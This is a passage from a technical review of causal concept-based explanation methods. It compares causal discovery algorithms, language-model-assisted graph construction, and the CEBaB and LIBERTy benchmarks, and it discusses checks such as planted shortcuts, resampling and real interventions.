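The fourth graph had an arrow from every concept to the score and none between concepts. ICA-LiNGAM assumes that the noise in each concept is independent of that concept's causes, which can't hold for the yes-or-no bird concepts unless the causes have no influence or determine the concept completely.

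The table gives the fidelity on test data for the versions without the independence penalty.

| Graph | Birds, global | Birds, local | Fraud network, global | Fraud network, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 92.8% | 98.4% | 96.1% | 99.3% |
| ICA-LiNGAM | 93.9% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 99.4% |
| NO TEARS | 94.3% | 98.7% | 96.6% | 99.1% |
| No arrows between concepts | 93.8% | 98.6% | 96.4% | 99.4% |

There are 12 combinations of classifier and variant, counting the second fraud classifier and the versions with the penalty. Within each combination, the fidelity of the four graphs differs by at most 1.5 percentage points. NO TEARS has the highest fidelity in four combinations, PC and ICA-LiNGAM in three each, and the graph without arrows between concepts in two. This is close to what we would expect if the graph made no difference to fidelity. For the birds, the graph without arrows between concepts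 has the highest concept accuracy in all four variants, though by less than half a percentage point.

In the local variant for birds, the surrogates using the ICA-LiNGAM and PC graphs had nearly the same fidelity but gave different explanations. Setting a concept to "present" produced attributions with a variance of 0.08 under the ICA-LiNGAM graph and 0.20 under the PC graph. Other training settings also varied and may explain part of this difference. Still, an analyst who compared the two surrogates by fidelity alone would have no reason to expect different explanations.

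This is a problem for the procedure that Moreira and colleagues suggest for expert-drawn graphs. The expert draws a graph, trains DiConStruct on it, and accepts it if the fidelity is close to 100%, the concept accuracy matches a benchmark and the noise terms are independent. Their results suggest that the fidelity and accuracy checks have little power to reject a wrong graph. The independence check is better. For the portraits, it would reject the graph without arrows between concepts, because the association between gray hair and wrinkles would make their noise terms dependent. But each of the three equivalent graphs has equations with independent noise, so the check can't distinguish between them.

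When fidelity and accuracy are both low, the procedure lets the expert either start again or remove weak arrows and add direct causes, including causes of the score. An expert who repeats this several times is fitting a graph to the data by hand rather than supplying knowledge.

### Combining data with background knowledge

De Felice and colleagues get the connections from data and the missing directions from a language model. They start with Greedy Equivalence Search (GES), which adds edges as long as they improve a measure of fit that penalises complexity. It then removes edges on the same basis. It outputs a partly directed graph, with arrows where all the equivalent graphs agree on the direction and plain lines elsewhere. For each plain line, a language model with access to relevant documents chooses a direction or deletes the line as an accidental correlation. They ask the model about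 each line ten times and take the most common answer.

They tested this on 10,000 simulated cases from each of five published networks whose true graphs are known. The networks cover lung disease (Asia), proteins in human cells (Sachs), car insurance (Insurance), patient monitoring (Alarm) and hail forecasts (Hailfinder). The table counts the mistaken edges, including any left without a direction. A "flat" graph has an arrow from every concept to the prediction and no other arrows, as in an ordinary concept bottleneck model.

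| | Asia | Sachs | Insurance | Alarm | Hailfinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows in the true graph | 8 | 17 | 52 | 46 | 66 |
| Mistakes: flat graph | 11 | 23 | 74 | 78 | 117 |
| Mistakes: language model alone | 13 | 20 | 351 | 543 | 107 |
| Mistakes: GES alone | 3 | 17 | 19 | 13 | 22 |
| Mistakes: GES, then language model | 1 | 7 | 18 | 10 | 22 |

The Sachs network illustrates Markov equivalence. GES found all 17 edges but could not direct any of them, so a plain error count marks every edge as wrong. De Felice and colleagues also report a weighted score that shows what kind of errors these were. It adds 1/5 for a true edge left undirected, 1/4 for a missing one and 1/3 for a reversed one. GES scored 3.4, which is exactly 17 × 1/5. More data wouldn't have helped, because GES needs a collider in which two unconnected variables have a common effect before it can start directing edges,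 and this network has none.

After the language model's decisions, seven mistakes remained, with a score of 1.83. Only one reversed arrow and six missing ones give this score (1/3 + 6/4), so the model deleted six real connections and directed ten of the remaining eleven correctly. Letting it delete connections did more harm here than its error about direction.

Language models did much worse when they had to find the connections themselves. For Alarm, the model alone was wrong about 543 of the 666 pairs of variables. For Insurance, it was supposedly wrong about all 351 pairs, which would mean that it connected every unrelated pair and got every real arrow wrong. That is hard to believe and may be due to a fault in the set-up. Still, the overall pattern is clear enough to justify using a language model to choose the direction of connections that the data support, rather than to propose the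 whole graph.

These results may be too optimistic for two reasons. First, the networks are standard examples, so a language model may have seen their graphs in training. GPT-5 made three mistakes on Sachs, compared with an average of 8.5 for GPT-4o. This could be because GPT-5 knows more biology or because it remembers the graph better. Second, the results depended partly on retrieved documents. Without them, the mistakes on Sachs rose from 7 to 12.

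Second, the discovery data were ideal, with every variable measured and no errors in the labels. Even so, cutting the data from 10,000 cases to 500 raised the number of mistakes from 18 to 35 for Insurance and from 22 to 47 for Hailfinder. The chest X-ray study of Sani and colleagues had only 239 images.

### Why accuracy doesn't reveal a wrong graph

De Felice and colleagues proved that their model can approximate any function whatever the graph. To check this, they trained it on graphs in which they had randomly reversed, added or removed edges. On each of the five networks, the accuracy of the final prediction was at most 1.6 points lower when they altered all the edges than when they altered 5%. They present this as robustness, which is fair if only the predictions matter. But it also undermines their argument that the learned graphs must be good because they give about the same accuracy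 as the true ones, since badly damaged graphs do nearly as well.

A missing concept can be equally hard to notice. When De Felice and colleagues reduced the Asia network to smoking and shortness of breath, an ordinary bottleneck model's accuracy at predicting shortness of breath fell from 71.2% to 56.0%, which would have shown a developer that smoking alone wasn't enough. Their own model's accuracy hardly changed, from 71.4% to 70.8%, because its weights depend on the input and can carry the missing information.

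A graph can describe the world correctly but misdescribe the network, as an experiment with coloured digits shows. In the training images, all the odd digits were green and the even ones were red or blue. GES connected colour to whether the digit was odd, and the language model correctly removed the connection. But when the researchers reversed the colours in the test images, the model with the corrected graph failed like all the others, because the part that reads the image had learned to use colour. Anyone who took the graph as a description of the network would have wrongly concluded that the network ignored colour.

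Removing the arrow did help when the researchers gave the model the correct digit. The model then classified digits as odd or even with about 90% accuracy, and it gained more from this correction than any other model. The arrows matter when someone intervenes on the concepts, so tests of a graph should include interventions.

### A model's graph need not match the world's

The graph may need to match the model's reasoning rather than the world. *Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between finding out how the world works and finding out how a model reaches its predictions. It gives the example of a model that infers smoking from lung cancer and then predicts a heart attack from smoking. Although smoking causes lung cancer in the world, the model uses the value for lung cancer to determine the value for smoking, so an accurate graph of the model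 has an arrow from lung cancer to smoking. Reversing that arrow to match the biology would make the explanation false.

Their own model makes its predictions by following a graph that it learns in training. It first estimates every concept from the input, then predicts each concept again from the estimates of the others. Training removes weak links and penalises cycles, which leaves a graph that the model can follow from causes to effects. The starting weights come from conditional entropy, the uncertainty about one concept that remains when another is known. This can differ between the two directions, but the difference says nothing about causes:

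```
H(A | B) - H(B | A) = H(A) - H(B)
```

The direction that the starting weights favour depends only on how evenly each concept divides the data. In the portraits, half of the people have each concept, so the starting weights would favour neither direction. This is acceptable for a model graph, since any direction learned in training becomes part of the computation.

Learning the graph during training gave about the same accuracy as fixing it in advance with a causal discovery algorithm. On CelebA, the two versions predicted 78.2% and 78.4% of the labels correctly, compared with 79.6% for a black-box network. On a small synthetic dataset, the figures were 88.2%, 89.4% and 90.2%.

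The graph learned from CelebA has an arrow from "attractive" to "wearing lipstick". This can be a correct description of the model, though it would be an odd claim about people. In another example, however, switching "wearing lipstick" on also changes "not attractive" to "attractive". An acyclic graph can't have influence running in both directions, so the two examples presumably come from different training runs. If so, retraining the same design on the same photographs can change even the model's graph, and each explanation applies only to the run that produced it.

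Dominici and colleagues use the graph to remove unwanted influences. If a developer fixes every concept directly downstream of "attractive", changing "attractive" can no longer affect anything further along. In their tests, this reduced the effect to zero, while the same operation left about 98% to 106% of it in ordinary bottleneck models and a related design. The architecture guarantees the zero, but only for changes to the value of "attractive" inside the model. Each concept also receives information directly from the photograph, so a photograph of a less attractive person could still change the prediction. An auditor who cares about the effect on people would need to test that separately.

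None of this gives us the model graph of an existing classifier, since the guarantee comes from building the graph into a new model.

### Arrows from a language model's reasoning

A language model can also supply both the concepts and the arrows. Yu and Zhao (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into a Graph of Concept Predictors*, do this to train small text classifiers that imitate a large model. The large model lists the yes-or-no concepts that a human annotator would check, in order, and names the earlier concepts on which each one depends. For a restaurant review, it might judge the food and the service and then derive an overall impression from both. These dependencies become possible arrows. The large model then marks the concepts in a sample of texts, and a statistical test decides which arrows to keep:

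```
keep c_i → c_j  if  I(c_i; c_j | text) / min( H(c_i), H(c_j) ) > threshold
```

I is the mutual information between the two concepts given the text, and H is entropy. The data can only delete arrows, not add or reverse them. Because mutual information is the same in both directions, each arrow's direction comes entirely from the order in which the language model listed the concepts.

That order is likely to run from evidence to conclusion. If asked about the portraits, a model would probably list gray hair and wrinkles first and derive "old" from them, which gives G → O ← W. As a world graph, this is the only arrangement that the data rule out, because it makes gray hair and wrinkles independent. The test wouldn't detect this error, since it only examines arrows that the model proposed. The graph could still be a reasonable design for a classifier that predicts age from a picture.

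The method also drops concepts whose marks look close to random, using the condition H(c)/log 2 > η. If H(c) is the entropy of the marks across the sample, as seems likely from the formula, this removes any concept present in about half of the texts, including gray hair, wrinkles and old age, even if the model marks it reliably.

On eight text benchmarks, Yu and Zhao's classifier with a graph was 0.75 to 3.6 points more accurate than one with the concepts but no links between them. This comparison supports including the links, but it doesn't test whether their directions are right. They used a single large model as the source, and they note that the method can't represent concepts that reinforce each other.

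In COAT, a method from 2024, a language model proposes concepts and labels them in the data, a causal discovery algorithm searches for the arrows, and the results guide the model's next proposals. This lets the method add new concepts, which causal discovery alone cannot do. Markov equivalence can still leave the direction of some arrows undetermined, and errors in the language model's labels can produce false associations.

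### A procedure for choosing

The right source depends on the question, so someone building an explanation could proceed as follows:

1. Decide whether the question needs arrows between concepts. If it asks what happens when one concept changes and the others stay the same, edited images or texts can answer it without them.
2. Decide whether the graph should describe the world or the model. For a new model, build the graph into the computation. For an existing classifier with query-only access, label any model graph as a description of the surrogate.
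3. Test the arrows into the prediction by experiment, by changing a concept in the input and running the classifier. An expert's opinion is a poor substitute when this is possible.
4. For the arrows between concepts, write down only what domain knowledge settles, such as "gray hair does not cause age". Leave the rest open instead of guessing.
5. Run a discovery algorithm that allows for hidden causes, with these facts as constraints, on several resampled versions of the data. If an association remains that the expert can't explain, look for a missing concept before adding an arrow.
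6. Calculate the effect under every graph that is still possible and report the range.

If the graph has no hidden common causes, the last step only requires considering which of a concept's neighbours are its causes, because holding those constant removes the confounding from its total effect. A concept with three neighbours has at most eight possible sets of causes, however large the rest of the graph is. If hidden common causes remain possible, the range of effects has to allow for them too and will usually be wider.

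For the portraits, the data are consistent with three graphs, which give the effect of being old as 0.16, 0.36 or 0.52. Knowing that gray hair doesn't make people older excludes 0.16, and also knowing that wrinkles don't make people older excludes 0.36. An auditor who knows neither fact could still report that being old raises the score, since the effect is positive under all three graphs, but she should not give a single figure for its size.

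## Testing whether an explanation is right

An auditor who reports a range of effects for "being old" still needs evidence that the true effect lies inside it. Studies of concept-based explanations offer many kinds of evidence, and often treat any of them as a sign that the explanation is correct. But they test four different claims:

| Claim | Usual measures | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
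| People understand the concepts | Odd-one-out tests, matching tests, agreement on names | Whether the classifier responds to them |
| The concepts predict the output | Completeness, fidelity, prediction from parents | Whether changing a concept changes the output |
| The estimated effects are right | Distance from the effect of a real intervention | Whether the graph behind the estimate is right |
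| The graph's arrows are right | Comparison with a known graph, experiments on the concepts | How large the effects are |

A concept can be easy to recognise and help predict a classifier's score without having any effect on it. Suppose a portrait classifier computes its score as 0.1 + 0.6G, where G stands for gray hair, and ignores wrinkles. Everyone can recognise wrinkles, so they pass any test of understanding. They also help predict the score, which averages 0.544 for people with wrinkles and 0.256 for people without, even though their effect is zero. A graph can also give the right effects with the wrong arrows. For the original classifier, a graph without arrows between concepts gives the right effects for gray hair and wrinkles, but it omits the arrows from age, which causes both. Even correct arrows don't give the size of an effect, since the arrow from wrinkles to the score is the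 same whether the effect is 0.20 or 0.02.

Some experiments test two claims at once. CRAFT's participants used explanations to predict a network's answers, so an incorrect prediction could result from unclear concepts or wrong importance scores.

### Reviews edited by people

To check an estimated effect, we need to know the real one. Abraham and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, obtained reference effects by paying people to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Each edit had to make one concept (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or unmentioned, and leave everything else the same. The original and edited reviews total 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled the concepts in each text, and the majority label matched the intended one for 99% of the edits.

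The reference effect is the classifier's output for the edited review minus its output for the original. An explanation method's error is the average distance between this reference and the effect it predicts, measured by the three distances that Gat and colleagues later used: cosine distance, difference in vector length, and Euclidean distance. Suppose the true effect of a friendlier waiter on the probabilities of one to five stars is (0, 0, -0.2, -0.3, 0.5) and a method predicts changes half as large. The cosine distance is 0 because the direction is right. The predicted vector is too short by 0.31, and the Euclidean distance, which depends on both direction and length, is also 0.31.

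Abraham and colleagues compared published methods with two simple baselines. The first replaces the edited review with another original review that has the desired values for all four concepts. The second fits a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's output from the concept labels, then changes one label. Both get their labels from a separate model that reads the reviews. The table gives the errors for a BERT classifier, where lower is better. "Random guess" is the difference between two random lists of probabilities.

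| Method | Direction (cosine) | Size (difference in length) | Both (Euclidean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: matched review | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Baseline: logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Observed difference | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

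INLP had the lowest error for direction, but its lead over the matched review was within the variation between training runs. TCAV and ConceptSHAP predicted the direction no better than random guessing. The baselines did best on the other two measures.

This is somewhat unfair to TCAV. Abraham and colleagues adapted it to return a derivative for each star rating, but it doesn't take the direction of the change as input. It therefore gives the same answer when the food gets better and when it gets worse, and one of those answers must be wrong. Its average cosine distance will be close to 1, however accurate the derivatives are.

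The baselines aren't good either. TCAV's error in size is nearly as large as its Euclidean error, which suggests its estimates were close to zero. A method that always predicted "no effect" would therefore probably have a Euclidean error of about 0.8, similar to that of the matched review. A matched review has the right concept values, but it describes a different meal in different words, and the classifier may respond to those differences too.

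Human edits are also an imperfect reference. In 176 cases, two people separately edited the same review toward the same goal. The final star ratings of most pairs differed by at most one star, but a full star is more than the average effect of changing the sentiment about noise from negative to positive (0.72 stars).

A concept can affect a classifier's predictions differently from readers' ratings. Changing the service described in a review from negative to positive raised readers' ratings by 0.98 stars on average and BERT's predictions by 1.42, so a correct explanation of BERT would report an effect of 1.42.

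### Texts generated from a known causal model

Because CEBaB's editors kept the other concepts fixed, its reference is a direct effect. *LIBERTy* provides a total effect instead, by generating every text from a structural causal model whose equations are known. One of its three datasets consists of interviews with nurses. The equation for a nurse's years of experience is

```
experience group = 0.8 * age group + noise
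                   (rounded, and kept between 0 and 2)

age groups:         0 = 24-32      1 = 34-44      2 = 46-55
experience groups:  0 = 4-9 years  1 = 10-19      2 = 20-25
```

For a nurse in the youngest group with a noise value of 0.1, the equation gives 0.1, which rounds to 0, so she has 4–9 years of experience. If we move her to the oldest group and keep the same noise value, the equation gives 1.7, which rounds to 2, so she has 20–25 years. Age also affects her licence and seniority, which the model recomputes in the same way. GPT-4o then writes a new interview from the updated values.

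An editor following CEBaB's instructions would change only the age, so the nurse would be about 50 with 4–9 years of experience. Both counterfactuals are legitimate, but a classifier may respond to them differently, so a method that estimates one effect accurately can look inaccurate when tested against the other.

GPT-4o also receives a template for the structure of the text and a persona. A nurse's persona consists of three invented facts, each about one of the concepts but without stating its value. *LIBERTy* treats the template and persona as noise and keeps them the same in the counterfactual. It sets GPT-4o to choose the most likely word at each step, because random choices would add differences unrelated to the concept.

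The classifiers predict whether a nurse will experience violence at work, which disease the writer of a medical forum post has, and how strong a job applicant is. Each dataset has about 900 to 1,300 pairs of texts, with more than 300 words per text. The tests covered three models fine-tuned on the task (DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen model) and two general language models without task-specific training (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o).

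The error is the average of CEBaB's three distances. A second measure, order-faithfulness, is how often the method correctly predicts, for each class, which of two possible changes would raise the class's probability more. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a DeBERTa model fine-tuned for the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
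| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching with general sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching with a DeBERTa model not fine-tuned | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Texts edited by Gemini-1.5-Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept from the activations (LEACE) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The figures for LEACE cover only the disease data and the three fine-tuned models. An eighth method, ConceptSHAP with TCAV's concept directions, ranks concepts for the whole dataset and doesn't make predictions for single texts. In the two examples that *LIBERTy* prints, ConceptSHAP's top three included only one of the three most influential concepts.

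The best matching method's advantage may not carry over to other classifiers. Its error was 0.16 when the classifier was a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, like the matching network, and 0.48 when the classifier was GPT-4o. Someone explaining a classifier that differs a lot from the matching network should expect an error closer to 0.48.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Gat and colleagues found that generated texts did better than matched ones on CEBaB, but here the generated texts did worse. According to *LIBERTy*, this is because people and language models edit in the same way, changing as few words as possible. A method can then score well on CEBaB by imitating human editors, whether or not its edits follow the process that produced the texts.

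That is probably part of the explanation, but the new benchmark is also biased. The matched texts and the reference texts all come from GPT-4o, while the edited ones come partly from Gemini. If a classifier responds to GPT-4o's phrasing, matching will do better even if Gemini changes exactly the right concepts.

A comparison of four prompts on the job applications also raises doubts. The main tests used a prompt that tells Gemini to keep the confounders fixed and let the downstream concepts change. *LIBERTy* describes this prompt as the best of the four, but the paper's published scores rank it third, with an error of 0.57. The prompt that keeps every other concept fixed had the lowest error, 0.54. It should have done worse if Gemini's main failing were leaving downstream concepts unchanged. Gemini may guess badly how those concepts would change, since it isn't given the equations. Even with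 the better prompt, it would not have come close to the best matching method.

The generated texts don't always express the intended concepts. Human annotators could find or infer 94.2% of the concept values on average, but only 84.7% in the job applications. The reference effects for that dataset therefore include cases in which GPT-4o left a concept out or made it hard to notice. These effects are correct for texts generated this way, but they might be larger for applicants who state the same facts plainly.

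Neither benchmark tests whether a method can find the right arrows. A graph learned from the nurse interviews could match the equations perfectly and still not describe how a classifier processes the interviews. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues had no true graph of a language model's reasoning to compare theirs with, so they tested how well each variable's parents predicted it. Developers of such methods could at least try them on a small classifier whose computation they wrote by hand.

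### Planting a shortcut

Most users have neither edited texts nor a known causal model for their data, but they can create a case with a known answer. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They added a mark to the training images of one class, so that a network could learn to recognise the class by the mark. In the hand X-rays, for example, they added a hospital tag to every image of a child before puberty. The other marks were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

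Training on such images doesn't guarantee that the network uses the mark, so they checked. They took images without the mark that the network assigned to other classes, added the mark, and counted how many switched to the marked class:

```
spurious score = P( prediction becomes the marked class when the mark is added,
                    given no mark and a different prediction before )
```

This is the probability of sufficiency from Bjøru and colleagues' framework, but with an exact edit instead of an image generator. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as relying on the mark if the score was above 0.85, and as normal if the score was below 0.1 for every mark and class.

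An explanation method can then fail in three ways. It can give the mark little importance in the network that relies on it, or a lot of importance in the normal network. If the user doesn't ask about the mark, the method can also give nearly the same explanation for both networks, so she would have no reason to suspect the mark.

TCAV could detect the tag and the stripes when the user tested them as concepts, but was less effective for the blur. When the mark was unknown, none of the methods reliably revealed it. TCAV scores only the concepts on the user's list, so it is likely to miss a mark the user doesn't know about. In an experiment, 200 people looked at a dog classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use. Without a warning about possible shortcuts, no type of explanation helped them detect the problem. With a warning,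 only TCAV helped, and only for visible marks.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) finds, more optimistically, that explanations, including those from concept extraction, contain a significant amount of information about whether a network relies on a shortcut, even when nobody knows the shortcut in advance. The two results are compatible because a statistical difference between explanations may be too subtle for a person to notice or interpret. When the shortcut is unknown, concept extraction also has an advantage over TCAV because it can return a concept that nobody specified.

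Planting a shortcut requires the training data and a new round of training. It also tests the explanation method on a different network from the one the user wants to explain. A method that finds a planted hospital tag may still miss a difference in exposure between two X-ray machines.

### Made-up concepts

An easier check is to explain the classifier with a concept that can't affect it, such as Goyal and colleagues' coin-toss labels. But these labels can't be used to detect confounding, because they aren't associated with anything in the picture.

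A biased coin makes the test harder. In the portrait collection, give a meaningless label "A" to a random 80% of the old people and a random 20% of the young people. Nothing in a portrait depends on its label except through age, so changing a person's label can't change the score. But people with the label are more often gray and wrinkled:

```
mean score with A    = 0.1 + 0.6*0.68 + 0.2*0.74 = 0.656
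mean score without A = 0.1 + 0.6*0.32 + 0.2*0.26 = 0.344
```

A method that estimates causal effects should give the label an effect of about 0. If it gives a value near 0.31, it is measuring the association instead. An image generator trained with this label alone would fail, because it would learn to draw older faces for "A". A generator that also received each person's age could pass. The test needs a label for the possible confounder of the concept of interest, so it can't detect unrecorded confounders.

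For TCAV, a made-up concept should score no more extremely than random sets of pictures do. The experiments with coloured bars suggest that TCAV would often fail this test. When 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red, the classifier ignored colour completely, but Goyal and colleagues report a TCAV score of 0.76 for colour.

### Resampling the data

The simplest way to check a learned graph is to repeat the discovery on resampled data, as Sani and colleagues did, and see which edges persist. An edge that appears in only half of the samples, or often changes direction, is too uncertain to report as a finding. If more data can be added, for example by generating new texts with a language model, the user can also count how many edges change from one round to the next. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues used this count to decide whether new texts were still changing the graph.

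Persistence has no natural threshold, because an accidental association in the original data will reappear in many of the samples. A user can find a threshold by shuffling the predictions among the inputs and repeating the whole procedure. Any edge between a concept and the shuffled predictions must be due to chance. If the most persistent of these edges appears in 60% of the samples, an edge that appears in 65% with the unshuffled predictions is only weak evidence of a real association. Several shuffles give a better idea of how persistent chance edges can be.

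An edge that passes this test reflects a real association, but a hidden common cause or the way the images were selected may have produced that association. This could be true of the edge from effusion in the chest X-ray study.

### Changing real inputs

Someone who claims that adding a concept raises the score by a certain amount should test this on real inputs, which requires only query access to the classifier. They write down the predicted effect, prepare pairs of inputs that differ in the concept, run the classifier on both versions and compare the average difference with the prediction. For text, people can make the edits, as they did for CEBaB. For images, a new photograph of the same scene is better than an edited one, because editing software can leave traces that the classifier responds to.

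The number of pairs needed depends on how precise the claim is. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 100 pairs has a standard error of 0.03. That is enough to distinguish an effect of 0.60 from one of 0.696 with reasonable confidence, but distinguishing 0.60 from 0.63 as reliably would take about 1,000 pairs.

The explanation fails if the measured effect differs from the predicted one by clearly more than the sampling error. Before rejecting the explanation, the user should check the edits by making others that leave the concept unchanged, such as rewording a sentence about the waiter without making him any friendlier. If these change the score as much as the edits that alter the concept, the experiment hasn't isolated the concept. The user should also vary how the concept appears in the inputs, because its effect can depend on how it appears.
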